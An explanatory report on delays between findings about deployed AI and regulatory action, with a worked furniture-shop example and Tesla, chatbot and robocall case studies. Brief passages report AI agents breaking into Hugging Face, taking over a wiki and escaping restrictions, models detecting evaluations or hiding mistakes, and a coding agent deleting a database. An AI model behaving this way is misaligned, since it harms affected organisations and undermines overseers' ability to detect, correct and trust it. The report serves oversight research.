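# How findings from deployed AI systems reach regulators, why it takes so long, and what could cut the delay to weeks

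## What is the path from a deployed AI system to a government decision?

AI systems already in use sometimes fail in ways their makers did not foresee. A government can respond only after a public authority has received evidence of the failure and decided what to do. The evidence takes the form of a finding, a documented result about how an AI system behaves. Before it reaches the government, a finding often passes through the developer, which builds the model (EU law says "provider"), and the deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work.

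### One finding, from the first log entry to a binding order

In an invented example, an online furniture shop in an EU country uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human supervision, to answer customers' emails. The shop is the deployer, and the underlying model comes from a developer abroad. One Monday the agent answers a question about a late sofa and attaches another customer's order history, address and phone number. The log records which account the agent opened and where it sent the reply, but nobody reads the log.

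The developer has automatic checks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers: filters screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews cover stored logs. The filters look mainly for harmful or forbidden content, so a polite email about a sofa may not trigger them. The same paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the shop's case, a customer writes in on day 40 to ask why she has a stranger's address. Outsiders find real leaks too. SC Media covered an analysis by Jeremiah Fowler, an outside security researcher, of a leak at Sears Home Services, a US appliance repair company. Unsecured databases behind the company's customer-service bots had exposed nearly 3.7 million records.

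The complaint then moves up within the company. A support worker passes it to an engineer, who searches the log and by day 47 has confirmed 212 similar emails. The engineer tells the privacy officer, who asks the lawyers whether the law requires a report. Somebody also has to ask the developer whether the fault is in the model or in how the shop connected it to its customer files. The developer cannot see the shop's settings, so it asks for logs. This is a common problem. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that even developers, hosts and application providers have only partial information about AI in use.

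On day 50 the shop reports the breach to the national data protection authority, as the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) requires. The shop considers the report on time because it counts the three-day legal deadline from the engineer's confirmation, not from the complaint.

An official at the authority reads the notice alongside many others, judges its urgency and starts to check it. Early reports tend to include little about causes. The European Commission's form for AI incidents, for example, initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it leaves the definitive cause to a final report. So the official writes back to request the logs. The cause also affects who should handle the case, since a fault in the model may concern a different authority from a fault in the shop's settings.

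On day 140 the authority orders the shop to cut off the agent's access to customer files. The shop needs another 20 days to move the work back to human staff, so the order has no effect until day 160. GDPRLocal's *AI Data Breach Risks, Cases, and Prevention* describes a comparable decision on 30 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach.

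### The four lags and their sum

The stages of the shop's case fall into four periods of waiting:

- Detection lag runs from the event to the moment someone notices it (40 days).
- Disclosure lag runs from noticing the event to telling a public authority (10 days). Escalation inside the company happens here.
- Decision lag runs from the authority's being told to its taking a decision (90 days), and so takes in triage and checking.
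- Implementation lag runs from the decision to a change in what companies do (20 days).

Each period starts where the one before it ends, so they add up:

total delay = detection lag + disclosure lag + decision lag + implementation lag

The total for the shop is 160 days. The regulator hears of the problem on day 50, a date that depends on the shop's monitoring, its lawyers and the reporting law. The regulator acts on day 140, which depends on its staff, its powers and the standard of proof it has to meet.

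Some official paperwork already makes part of this measurable. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected, when the company became aware that it had to report, and when it submitted the report. An official could use these dates to calculate the detection lag and to split the disclosure lag into the time the company took to conclude that the event was reportable and the time it then took to file. The form has no field for what the authority did next.

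The total delay is the sum of the delays at each stage, so speeding up a stage by a given percentage saves more time when that stage is longer. The figures below are illustrative and in days.

| Scenario | Detection | Disclosure | Decision | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The furniture shop | 40 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 160 |
| Shop reports on the day of the complaint | 40 | 0 | 90 | 20 | 150 |
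| Authority decides in half the time | 40 | 10 | 45 | 20 | 115 |
| Nobody notices the leak for 400 days | 400 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 520 |
| The same leak, with the decision in half the time | 400 | 10 | 45 | 20 | 475 |

Instant reporting would cut the shop's total delay by 6%, while halving the decision lag would save 45 days, or 28%. Where a leak stays hidden for more than a year, saving the same 45 days cuts the total by less than 9%, and the money would be better spent on monitoring. The best stage to shorten therefore depends on the finding. It is also hard to cut the delay to weeks with one reform, because the shop's case would still take 130 days even if disclosure and implementation took no time.

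The sum leaves out two possibilities. A journalist or researcher may publish the finding before the company reports it. The authority would then learn of it from the news, and the company's delay in reporting would hardly matter. A sensible shop would also switch the agent off on day 40 without waiting for an order. That would stop its own leak early, but other businesses running the same agent would still go without a warning for the remaining 120 days.

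### What tests, monitoring and incidents can show

The shop's finding came from an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. Two other kinds of finding can also start the process, and authorities give them different weight.

A test before release can show what a model is capable of. There is no detection lag in the ordinary sense, because there is no event to detect. A tester might discover that the model mixes up two accounts when both are open in one conversation, but that wouldn't show how often the mix-up would happen in a particular shop. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report, give several reasons for caution: most tests take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

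Tests can overstate or understate what a deployed model can do. In some of its tests, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum abilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that this limits how directly the results apply to normal customer use. The institute has also warned that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

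Unlike a test, monitoring a system in use covers real customers in real settings and gives some idea of how often a problem occurs. The shop's log could have shown that 212 of the thousands of emails the agent sent were misdirected, but not what the recipients did with the addresses. Monitoring also covers only what somebody chose to record, and recording more of what customers write raises privacy problems. Practitioners at the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report complained that it is often unclear what to monitor and what to do once an anomaly appears.

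An incident proves that a harm can happen, so it is the most persuasive kind of finding for a minister or a judge, but it is also the last to arrive. A single incident doesn't show how often the harm occurs or, without investigation, what caused it. The public record of incidents is also skewed, because tracking depends heavily on news coverage, according to one workshop participant. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, would give earlier warning. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The UK government said in October 2026 that it would look at how near misses could be identified and reported (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

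### What a government can decide

Some ways of acting on a finding are much faster than others. For example, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can respond to evidence about a medicine with measures ranging from a new warning label to removal from the market. For AI, the options are roughly as follows, from fastest to slowest.

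A public warning needs no legal finding, so an authority could tell businesses within a day that a certain type of email agent has been mixing up accounts. The warning is not legally binding, and a mistaken one hurts a company that did nothing wrong.

An information request comes next. It leaves the agent running but obliges the company to hand over the evidence regulators need for stronger measures. Guidance on existing law takes longer, because officials must settle what the law means and often consult on the draft. For example, a data protection authority might state that an email misdirected by an AI agent counts as a personal data breach like any other. The European Commission opened a consultation when it published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

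An order to one company has to rest on evidence about that company and survive a challenge in court, and it changes only the furniture shop's behaviour. A general rule applies to every shop, but the regulator first has to consult the whole industry and show that the rule is workable. Such a rule might require any agent with access to customer accounts to verify the recipient before sending. A statute is slowest because it needs a parliamentary majority, but it is the only option on the list that can give an authority new powers.

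The ranking has exceptions. For example, Italy's order against OpenAI came in the same month as the breach, faster than most guidance. An authority can skip steps if it already has the power to act and considers the matter urgent, which is one reason the choice of authority matters so much.

### Who can give orders

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026),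 it can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, and finally require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. Fines reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. If a developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, Christoph adds, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Negotiating may well produce a better fix than a contested order would, but it also accounts for part of the decision lag.

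In the United States, some reports go to state offices. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, reports of "critical safety incidents" go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office collects the reports, but the state attorney general has to sue for penalties. The furniture shop's case, with a few hundred leaked addresses, would fall far outside the law's definition, so it would never reach the office.

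Sector regulators, which oversee one industry or one field of law, are often better placed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives three reasons to rely on them: they already hold powers over the same companies, the reporting route is familiar, and the law already recognises the harm. The data protection authority in the shop's case is one such regulator. Britain's equivalent is the Information Commissioner's Office, which was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A data protection authority sees the privacy breach but may have little to say about the model behind it.

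A government testing institute evaluates models, often with more technical skill than any regulator has, but it usually cannot tell a company to do anything. The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, is the best-known example. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that it "is not a regulator", that it will not designate any system as safe and that it is not responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations were meant to serve as an early warning system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute also cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's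 *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

One argument for the separation is that a company may show more to testers who cannot punish it, and the committee itself credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible. But the separation also adds a handover. If the institute had discovered the account mix-up in the shop's model, it could have told the developer, briefed ministers or published the result, but only another body could have issued a binding order. That body would first have had to understand the finding and check that it was sound. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, described the testing institute in July 2026 as disconnected from regulatory action and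 called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access and intervene.

In October 2026 the UK government tabled a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Unless Parliament grants such a power, a British finding about the shop's agent would have to go to the Information Commissioner's Office before anyone could order the shop to stop.

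## How long does the path take today?

The furniture shop's 160 days came from an invented example. Real findings have taken anywhere from 18 days to more than six years, as the three American cases below show. The two slow cases are crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and deaths linked to companion chatbots, programs that play a friend or partner. The fast one is a robocall (an automated phone call) that imitated President Biden's voice before a primary election.

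| | Tesla Autopilot | Companion chatbots | New Hampshire robocall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event taken as the start | 22 January 2018: first crash on the regulator's list | 28 February 2024: death of a 14-year-old user | 21 January 2024: the calls go out |
| Detection lag | Unknown | Unknown | Less than a day |
| Disclosure lag | Unknown (1,299 days together with detection) | Unknown (237 days together with detection) | About 1 day |
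| Decision lag | 851 days, to the recall of 12 December 2023 | 356 days, to the signing of a state law on 13 October 2025 | 17 days, to the ruling of 8 February 2024 |
| Implementation lag | Up to 110 days, until 90% of the cars had new software | 80 days, until the law took effect | None |
| Total | 2,260 days | 673 days | 18 days |

### Autopilot: 28 months from investigation to recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. On 13 August 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Teslas that had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven such crashes, which injured 17 people and killed one. The list gives the date of each crash but not when the agency heard of it, so it doesn't show how much of the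 1,299 days between the first crash and the investigation went to detection and how much to disclosure. Some of that time also passed before there were enough crashes to show a pattern. Two happened in 2018, none in the following 18 months, and the other nine between December 2019 and July 2021.

The 851 days that followed fall into three stretches. The preliminary evaluation took 299 days. NHTSA asked Tesla and twelve other manufacturers for data and closely reviewed 191 crashes in addition to those at emergency scenes. It set aside 85 of the 191 because something else had contributed, such as another driver's actions, or because there was too little information, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

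The engineering analysis took another 495 days before the agency began discussing its conclusions with the company. Drivers are legally responsible for supervising Autopilot, so NHTSA had to show that the design itself encouraged them not to, which was harder than establishing that the system had been on. Early evidence suggested that it did. In the emergency-scene crashes with usable data, nine of eleven cars had given the driver no alert about paying attention until the last minute before impact, so the drivers had apparently been meeting the system's requirements. To investigate further, the agency compared Autopilot with other makers' systems, evaluated cars itself and reviewed 956 crashes, of which 489 turned out to be unusable or irrelevant. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that the controls did not sufficiently ensure attention, and identifies at least 13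 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

The last stage, from the first of these discussions to the recall, took 57 days, or 7% of the decision lag. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but decided on 5 December 2023 to recall about two million cars. Most of the delay therefore came from gathering and interpreting evidence, and little of it from bargaining with the company.

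Implementation was quick because the recall was a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 1.82 million cars updated by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% of the total by the end of 2025. It is less clear whether the update removed the danger. In April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry into the fix, citing 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. The 110 days in the table measure how long the software took to reach cars, which may be easier to achieve than removing the danger.

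### What the crash-reporting order changed

Six weeks before it opened the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA tried to shorten the disclosure lag. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving within one calendar day of learning of them. The deadline starts when a carmaker receives information from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. A carmaker therefore can't argue, as the furniture shop did, that its deadline started only when an engineer confirmed the problem.

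The reports fed directly into the investigation, but they did not always arrive on time. In October 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), listing more than 100 potentially late reports, many about crashes that had happened months earlier. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem it said it had fixed.

The letter asks for the date on which Tesla first received notice of each crash. If Tesla's systems took three months to detect a crash, the delay is detection lag, and the legal deadline had not yet started. If somebody at the company knew about the crash during those months, the delay is disclosure lag, and Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Outsiders can't tell which kind of delay occurred. Because the deadline starts only when the company receives notice, even a strict one allows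 very late reports and gives the company little reason to improve its detection.

NHTSA has since loosened the deadline. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, allows five days for the most serious crashes. It also drops the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed away. The previous version had also required a follow-up report on the tenth day, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

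Four extra days add little to a decision lag of 851 days. The narrower criteria could matter more, because NHTSA opened the Autopilot case after crashes had accumulated, and a pattern takes longer to appear in fewer reports. The agency says that minor collisions rarely provide information it can act on. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it left the order unchanged, estimated that eliminating some duties had saved companies 5,639 hours of work a year, and declined to add near misses because that would increase the burden. It also plans to make the order, which otherwise expires in 2028, a permanent regulation.

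### Companion chatbots: a lawsuit as the first report

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the service Character.AI. No AI-specific law required the company to report such a death, and the case became widely known when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company nearly eight months later, on 22 October 2024. More suits followed, including one in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

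On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots. California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October. The law requires operators of these chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

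The commission's information request came 324 days after Garcia's lawsuit and California's statute came 356 days after it, although a request usually takes less time than a statute. The commission already had the power to send its questions in October 2024, so its procedures can't explain most of the wait. California had to write a new law, and the bill was introduced in January 2025 and became law in under nine months. The comparison is a little unfair to the commission, because one lawsuit is weak evidence of an industry-wide problem and later lawsuits strengthened the case. Still, a large part of the total delay came before anyone in government started work.

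### Why the robocall took 18 days

On Sunday 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in that Tuesday's primary. The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers need the recipient's consent before using one. The ruling took effect immediately.

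This was easier than the Autopilot case because voters noticed the calls at once and a recording was enough to show what had happened. Nobody had to examine hundreds of crashes to find out whether the technology or its user was at fault. The ruling also didn't require any company to redesign a product, so there was no remedy to negotiate.

Having a law that already applied probably mattered most. If the 1991 act had not covered artificial voices, the FCC would have had to wait for Congress, however clear the recording was. Italy's quick order against OpenAI also rested on existing law. In the two slow cases, no existing rule fit the facts as clearly. NHTSA could act against defects, but it first had to establish that a warning system was defective if drivers could satisfy it without really paying attention. California had no law on companion chatbots.

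It also helped that the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, two months before the New Hampshire calls, so its staff had already worked on the legal question. The ruling came about twelve weeks after that inquiry opened, too late for the voters concerned, who had gone to the polls on 23 January. The FCC did not finalise a $6 million fine against Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, until September 2024, eight months after they went out.

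### Why tables like this one mislead

The table includes only cases that ended in a government decision. It leaves out findings that regulators dropped or never looked at, because those have no final date, and this makes the path look faster than it is. Unfinished cases are also left out, so the slowest ones are missing at any given time. For example, NHTSA has been examining since 2024 how Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, performs in poor visibility. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' visibility was impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact (NHTSA, 2026). The agency moved the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a stage that typically comes before a potential recall.

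Other omissions from the table make the path look slower than it is. While NHTSA was investigating a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car remotely, the company sent out six software updates, the last in November 2025, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in April 2026 without further action because the incidents were few and minor. The agency stressed that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Owners got a fix, probably sooner than a recall would have delivered it, but the table leaves the case out because there was no decision to record.

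The start date is also a judgement, and for Autopilot it changes the answer by about 20 months. The table starts with the Culver City crash of January 2018, but one could start on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck trailer in Florida and its driver died. NHTSA opened an investigation 52 days later and closed it in January 2017. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) reports no defect in the design or performance of the systems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, was more critical. Its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* found that Autopilot's design let the driver disengage from driving for a prolonged period. NHTSA reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

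The recall came 7.6 years after the Florida crash, 5.9 years after the Culver City crash, four years after the start of the run of crashes in December 2019, and 2.3 years after the second investigation opened. Counting from the Florida crash seems too harsh, because it treats one death in 2016 as the same finding as 467 relevant crashes in 2023, even though the software had changed in between. Counting from the second investigation leaves out the time NHTSA spent hesitating before August 2021. The agency also later removed one of the original eleven crashes from its list, because the vehicle the Tesla had hit was parked out of traffic with its lights off.

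The chatbot case has the same problem. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot on a different app, Chai. Counting from that report would add eleven months to the total.

Findings take years in some important cases, but the robocall shows that this delay isn't inevitable. These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show what is typical.

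### A proposal to measure the delay properly

A better measure would follow every finding of a certain kind, including those that lead to no action. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes something similar for robots and their effects on jobs. He separates an observational lag, before deployment and its effects become reliably visible, from an institutional lag, between a verified signal and a substantive response. A third, distributive lag lasts until support reaches the affected workers. He would assess the first partly by reporting latency and the second by institutional response time. He argues that both should be used alongside a measure of coverage, because a government can respond quickly to the deployments it sees while most go unreported.

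Liu's paper is a framework and contains no measurements. In his example, an official review begins when robots' operating hours in a warehouse rise by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours in the same tasks fall by more than 10%. He describes these thresholds as illustrative and calls for pilots to test the indicators.

Liu's definitions would need tightening to fit the cases above. He sensibly does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as the end of the lag, but he does count the start of a formal regulatory review. By that rule, NHTSA's response to the Autopilot crashes was complete on 13 August 2021, and the 851 days before the recall are not counted. Regulators can open reviews very quickly. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an audit of the Cybercab's safety certification on 3 September 2026, the same day Tesla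 began commercial service with the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Later that month someone petitioned the agency to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones. It opened a file after 16 days, but only to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

His institutional clock also starts only once somebody has verified the signal. For Autopilot, verification took up most of the decision lag. A regulator could verify slowly, then act promptly, and still look good on this measure. Recording four dates for every finding would be harder to game: when the authority first heard of it, when it opened a review, when it made a binding decision and when the decision took effect.

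### How stale the evidence becomes

Delay is a bigger problem when the product changes quickly, because the regulator may act on evidence about a model that few people still use. If the evidence is L months old when the regulator acts, and the developer releases a new model every r months, the evidence is L/r generations behind.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. If these count as successive generations, a rough estimate of r is five months. The table applies both this value and half of it to the delays already described, as if each case had concerned a language model.

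| Delay | L (months) | Generations behind, r = 5 | Generations behind, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall, calls to ruling | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Furniture shop, leak to shutdown | 5.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Chatbots, first death to signed law | 19.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Autopilot, investigation to recall | 28.0 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

If releases are regular and an event happens at a random point in the cycle, L/r is the probability that a new model comes out before the government responds, as long as L is smaller than r. With a release interval of five months, that probability is about 12% for an 18-day response. It reaches 100% when the delay is five months, so a government can act on the current generation only if its total delay is shorter than that.

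The result depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. Counting each model as a generation would put the furniture shop's evidence about ten generations behind, which overstates the problem if the four models share most of their design and training.

A regulator can also keep adding new evidence during a long investigation. NHTSA's final crash analysis included reports up to 30 August 2023, so its newest evidence was three and a half months old at the time of the recall, 28 months after the case opened.

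A new version does not always fix the old fault. The agency found the same pattern of Autopilot crashes across every Tesla model and hardware version it examined, so years-old evidence still described the cars on the road. By contrast, six updates changed the remote-parking software while the investigation was running. L/r gives the number of releases that have gone by, but somebody has to rerun the test on the current model to find out whether the fault remains.

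## Who sees the problems first, and why does the information stay with them?

The customer who first noticed the furniture shop's leak had only one of the 212 misdirected emails. Evidence about deployed AI is often split up like this, so the first person to see a problem rarely sees how large it is.

### What developers and deployers can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can store conversations, count how often its filters flag abuse, and read complaints. It can also compare thousands of customers and notice patterns that no single customer could. For example, OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's mood worsened, and to judge whether the chatbot's behaviour caused this. In such conversations, the chatbot was roughly twice as likely to depart from the company's rules for its models. The search covers only users whose settings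 allow it, and it would miss people who are happy with a harmful answer.

A developer sees much less once somebody else runs its model, and a model that people download and run on their own computers sends no logs back. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and adapted its strategy as it spread. No developer's monitoring would have detected the worm.

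Deployers see what the agent did inside their own business and how customers reacted. Some failures are obvious, such as when a coding agent deleted a production database and all its backups in nine seconds (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). But many deployers are badly prepared to use what they see. The same article cites a survey by BSI Group, the British standards body, in which three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. Employees also use AI tools without their employer's approval, and the employer may have no record of that use.

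The company that hosts a model, which may be the developer or a cloud company, knows which businesses use it. An authority would need that information to warn every shop running the same email agent. Stein and Dunlop found in 2024 that outsiders could piece this kind of information together only from surveys and online activity. Competition authorities could request it, but mostly when they were examining a merger.

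### What neither of them sees

Some harm appears later, or to people who never used the system. If an AI tool rejects a job applicant because of her name, the employer sees a shortlist, the developer sees a routine request, and the applicant sees an ordinary rejection letter. Someone would have to compare many applications to find the bias. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend so heavily on context that they may become apparent only after deployment.

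Companies can also miss events that their own systems caused. In 2026, OpenAI was testing agents itself, with no deployer in between, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face told it several weeks later.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues that helps explain such failures. *New Report*, NIST's summary of their findings, sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. On every day of the leak, the shop's agent would have passed a check that the service was up.

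One practical barrier is that logs are scattered across the infrastructure. In the shop's case, the agent's actions might be in one log, the outgoing mail in another and the customer records in a third, perhaps at three companies. Human review is also hard to expand as fast as companies roll out AI. Methods for detecting deceptive behaviour have had little study, which matters when a model hides its mistakes. These findings come from three workshops and a literature review, so they show what practitioners struggle with but not how many incidents go unseen because of each problem.

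### The reasons for silence

Once a company has noticed a problem, it still has several reasons to keep quiet.

The lawyers' first concern is usually liability, because a written finding can become evidence in a lawsuit. A company has a legitimate interest in not admitting fault before it knows the cause, but it can still report the facts. The shop could state that 212 emails went to the wrong people between two dates and leave open whether the model or its own settings were responsible. To encourage early reports, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying out legal protection for companies that come forward.

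Reputation gives companies much less reason to withhold findings from a regulator than from the public, since a confidential report need not cause bad publicity. But it still gives them a reason not to look for problems, because the company that looks hardest finds the most and may appear the least safe. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website, an incident that a less careful company might have missed. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had reported the incident to the government itself.

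Competition discourages careful monitoring, which takes time and money that a rival may not spend. NIST lists this pressure among the barriers to oversight. It explains a company's reluctance but doesn't justify hiding a known danger. Competition also gives companies a better case for protecting data on who their customers are and how they use the product. Even so, other industries share comparable data with governments. Credit card providers, for example, continuously send anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, as Stein and Dunlop point out.

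Trade secrets cover a narrower set of facts, such as how a developer trained a model or what hidden instructions a deployer gave it. A first report rarely needs to include these facts. An investigator may need them later to establish what caused a problem, and could examine them under a duty of confidentiality.

User privacy is the best reason not to hand over raw logs. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom. The number of people affected, the dates, the model version and a description of the fault usually identify nobody, though they can in some cases, such as a single death that has already been in the news.

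A company may have good reason to delay publishing how an agent escaped its restrictions until it has fixed the weakness, because others could copy the method. That risk doesn't justify delaying a warning to the organisation whose systems the agent entered, or keeping the incident from the authority, because the first notice can omit the technical steps.

Finally, people may not know whether an event counts as an incident. A set of NIST slides counts about 23 organisations in incident reporting, 19 industry groups that share security warnings, seven that track AI or algorithmic incidents, and dozens more in neighbouring fields, and concludes that AI has no administrative boundaries. The furniture shop's leak could plausibly belong in several of these collections.

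In a stranger case, roughly 17,000 posts were discovered on a nearly abandoned German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. Outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the episode fitted neither category cleanly, and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks. A company can describe an odd event without classifying it, and if it is unsure of the category, it has a fair excuse for filing the report under the wrong heading.

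Employees who disagree with their company's silence cannot simply publish the finding themselves. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Such rules are common. They protect customers' data as well as the company, and whistleblower laws can sometimes override them. But managers usually decide whether to tell outsiders, and they also have to think about lawsuits and sales.

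None of these reasons rules out a short confidential notice that says what happened, when, to roughly how many people and with which model.

### Four of 307 incidents in company filings

Listed companies in the United States must disclose information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Their filings could therefore reveal AI incidents, even ones the company would rather not discuss. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often the filings do so.

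They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. They matched 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies that had built or used the systems involved. For each match, they searched the company's annual and quarterly reports, as well as its current reports, which announce major events, for the 12 months after the incident.

| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
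|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A later recheck moved one case from the second row to the first, bringing the first row to five. The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, reports that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of the passages are generic.

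Most of the incidents that did appear had a financial or legal consequence. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise. The filings were also slow. Chincholikar and Chawla found that 99.0% of incidents had no specific or legal disclosure within six months, so only three of the seven had appeared by then. Extending the search to two years added none to the seven.

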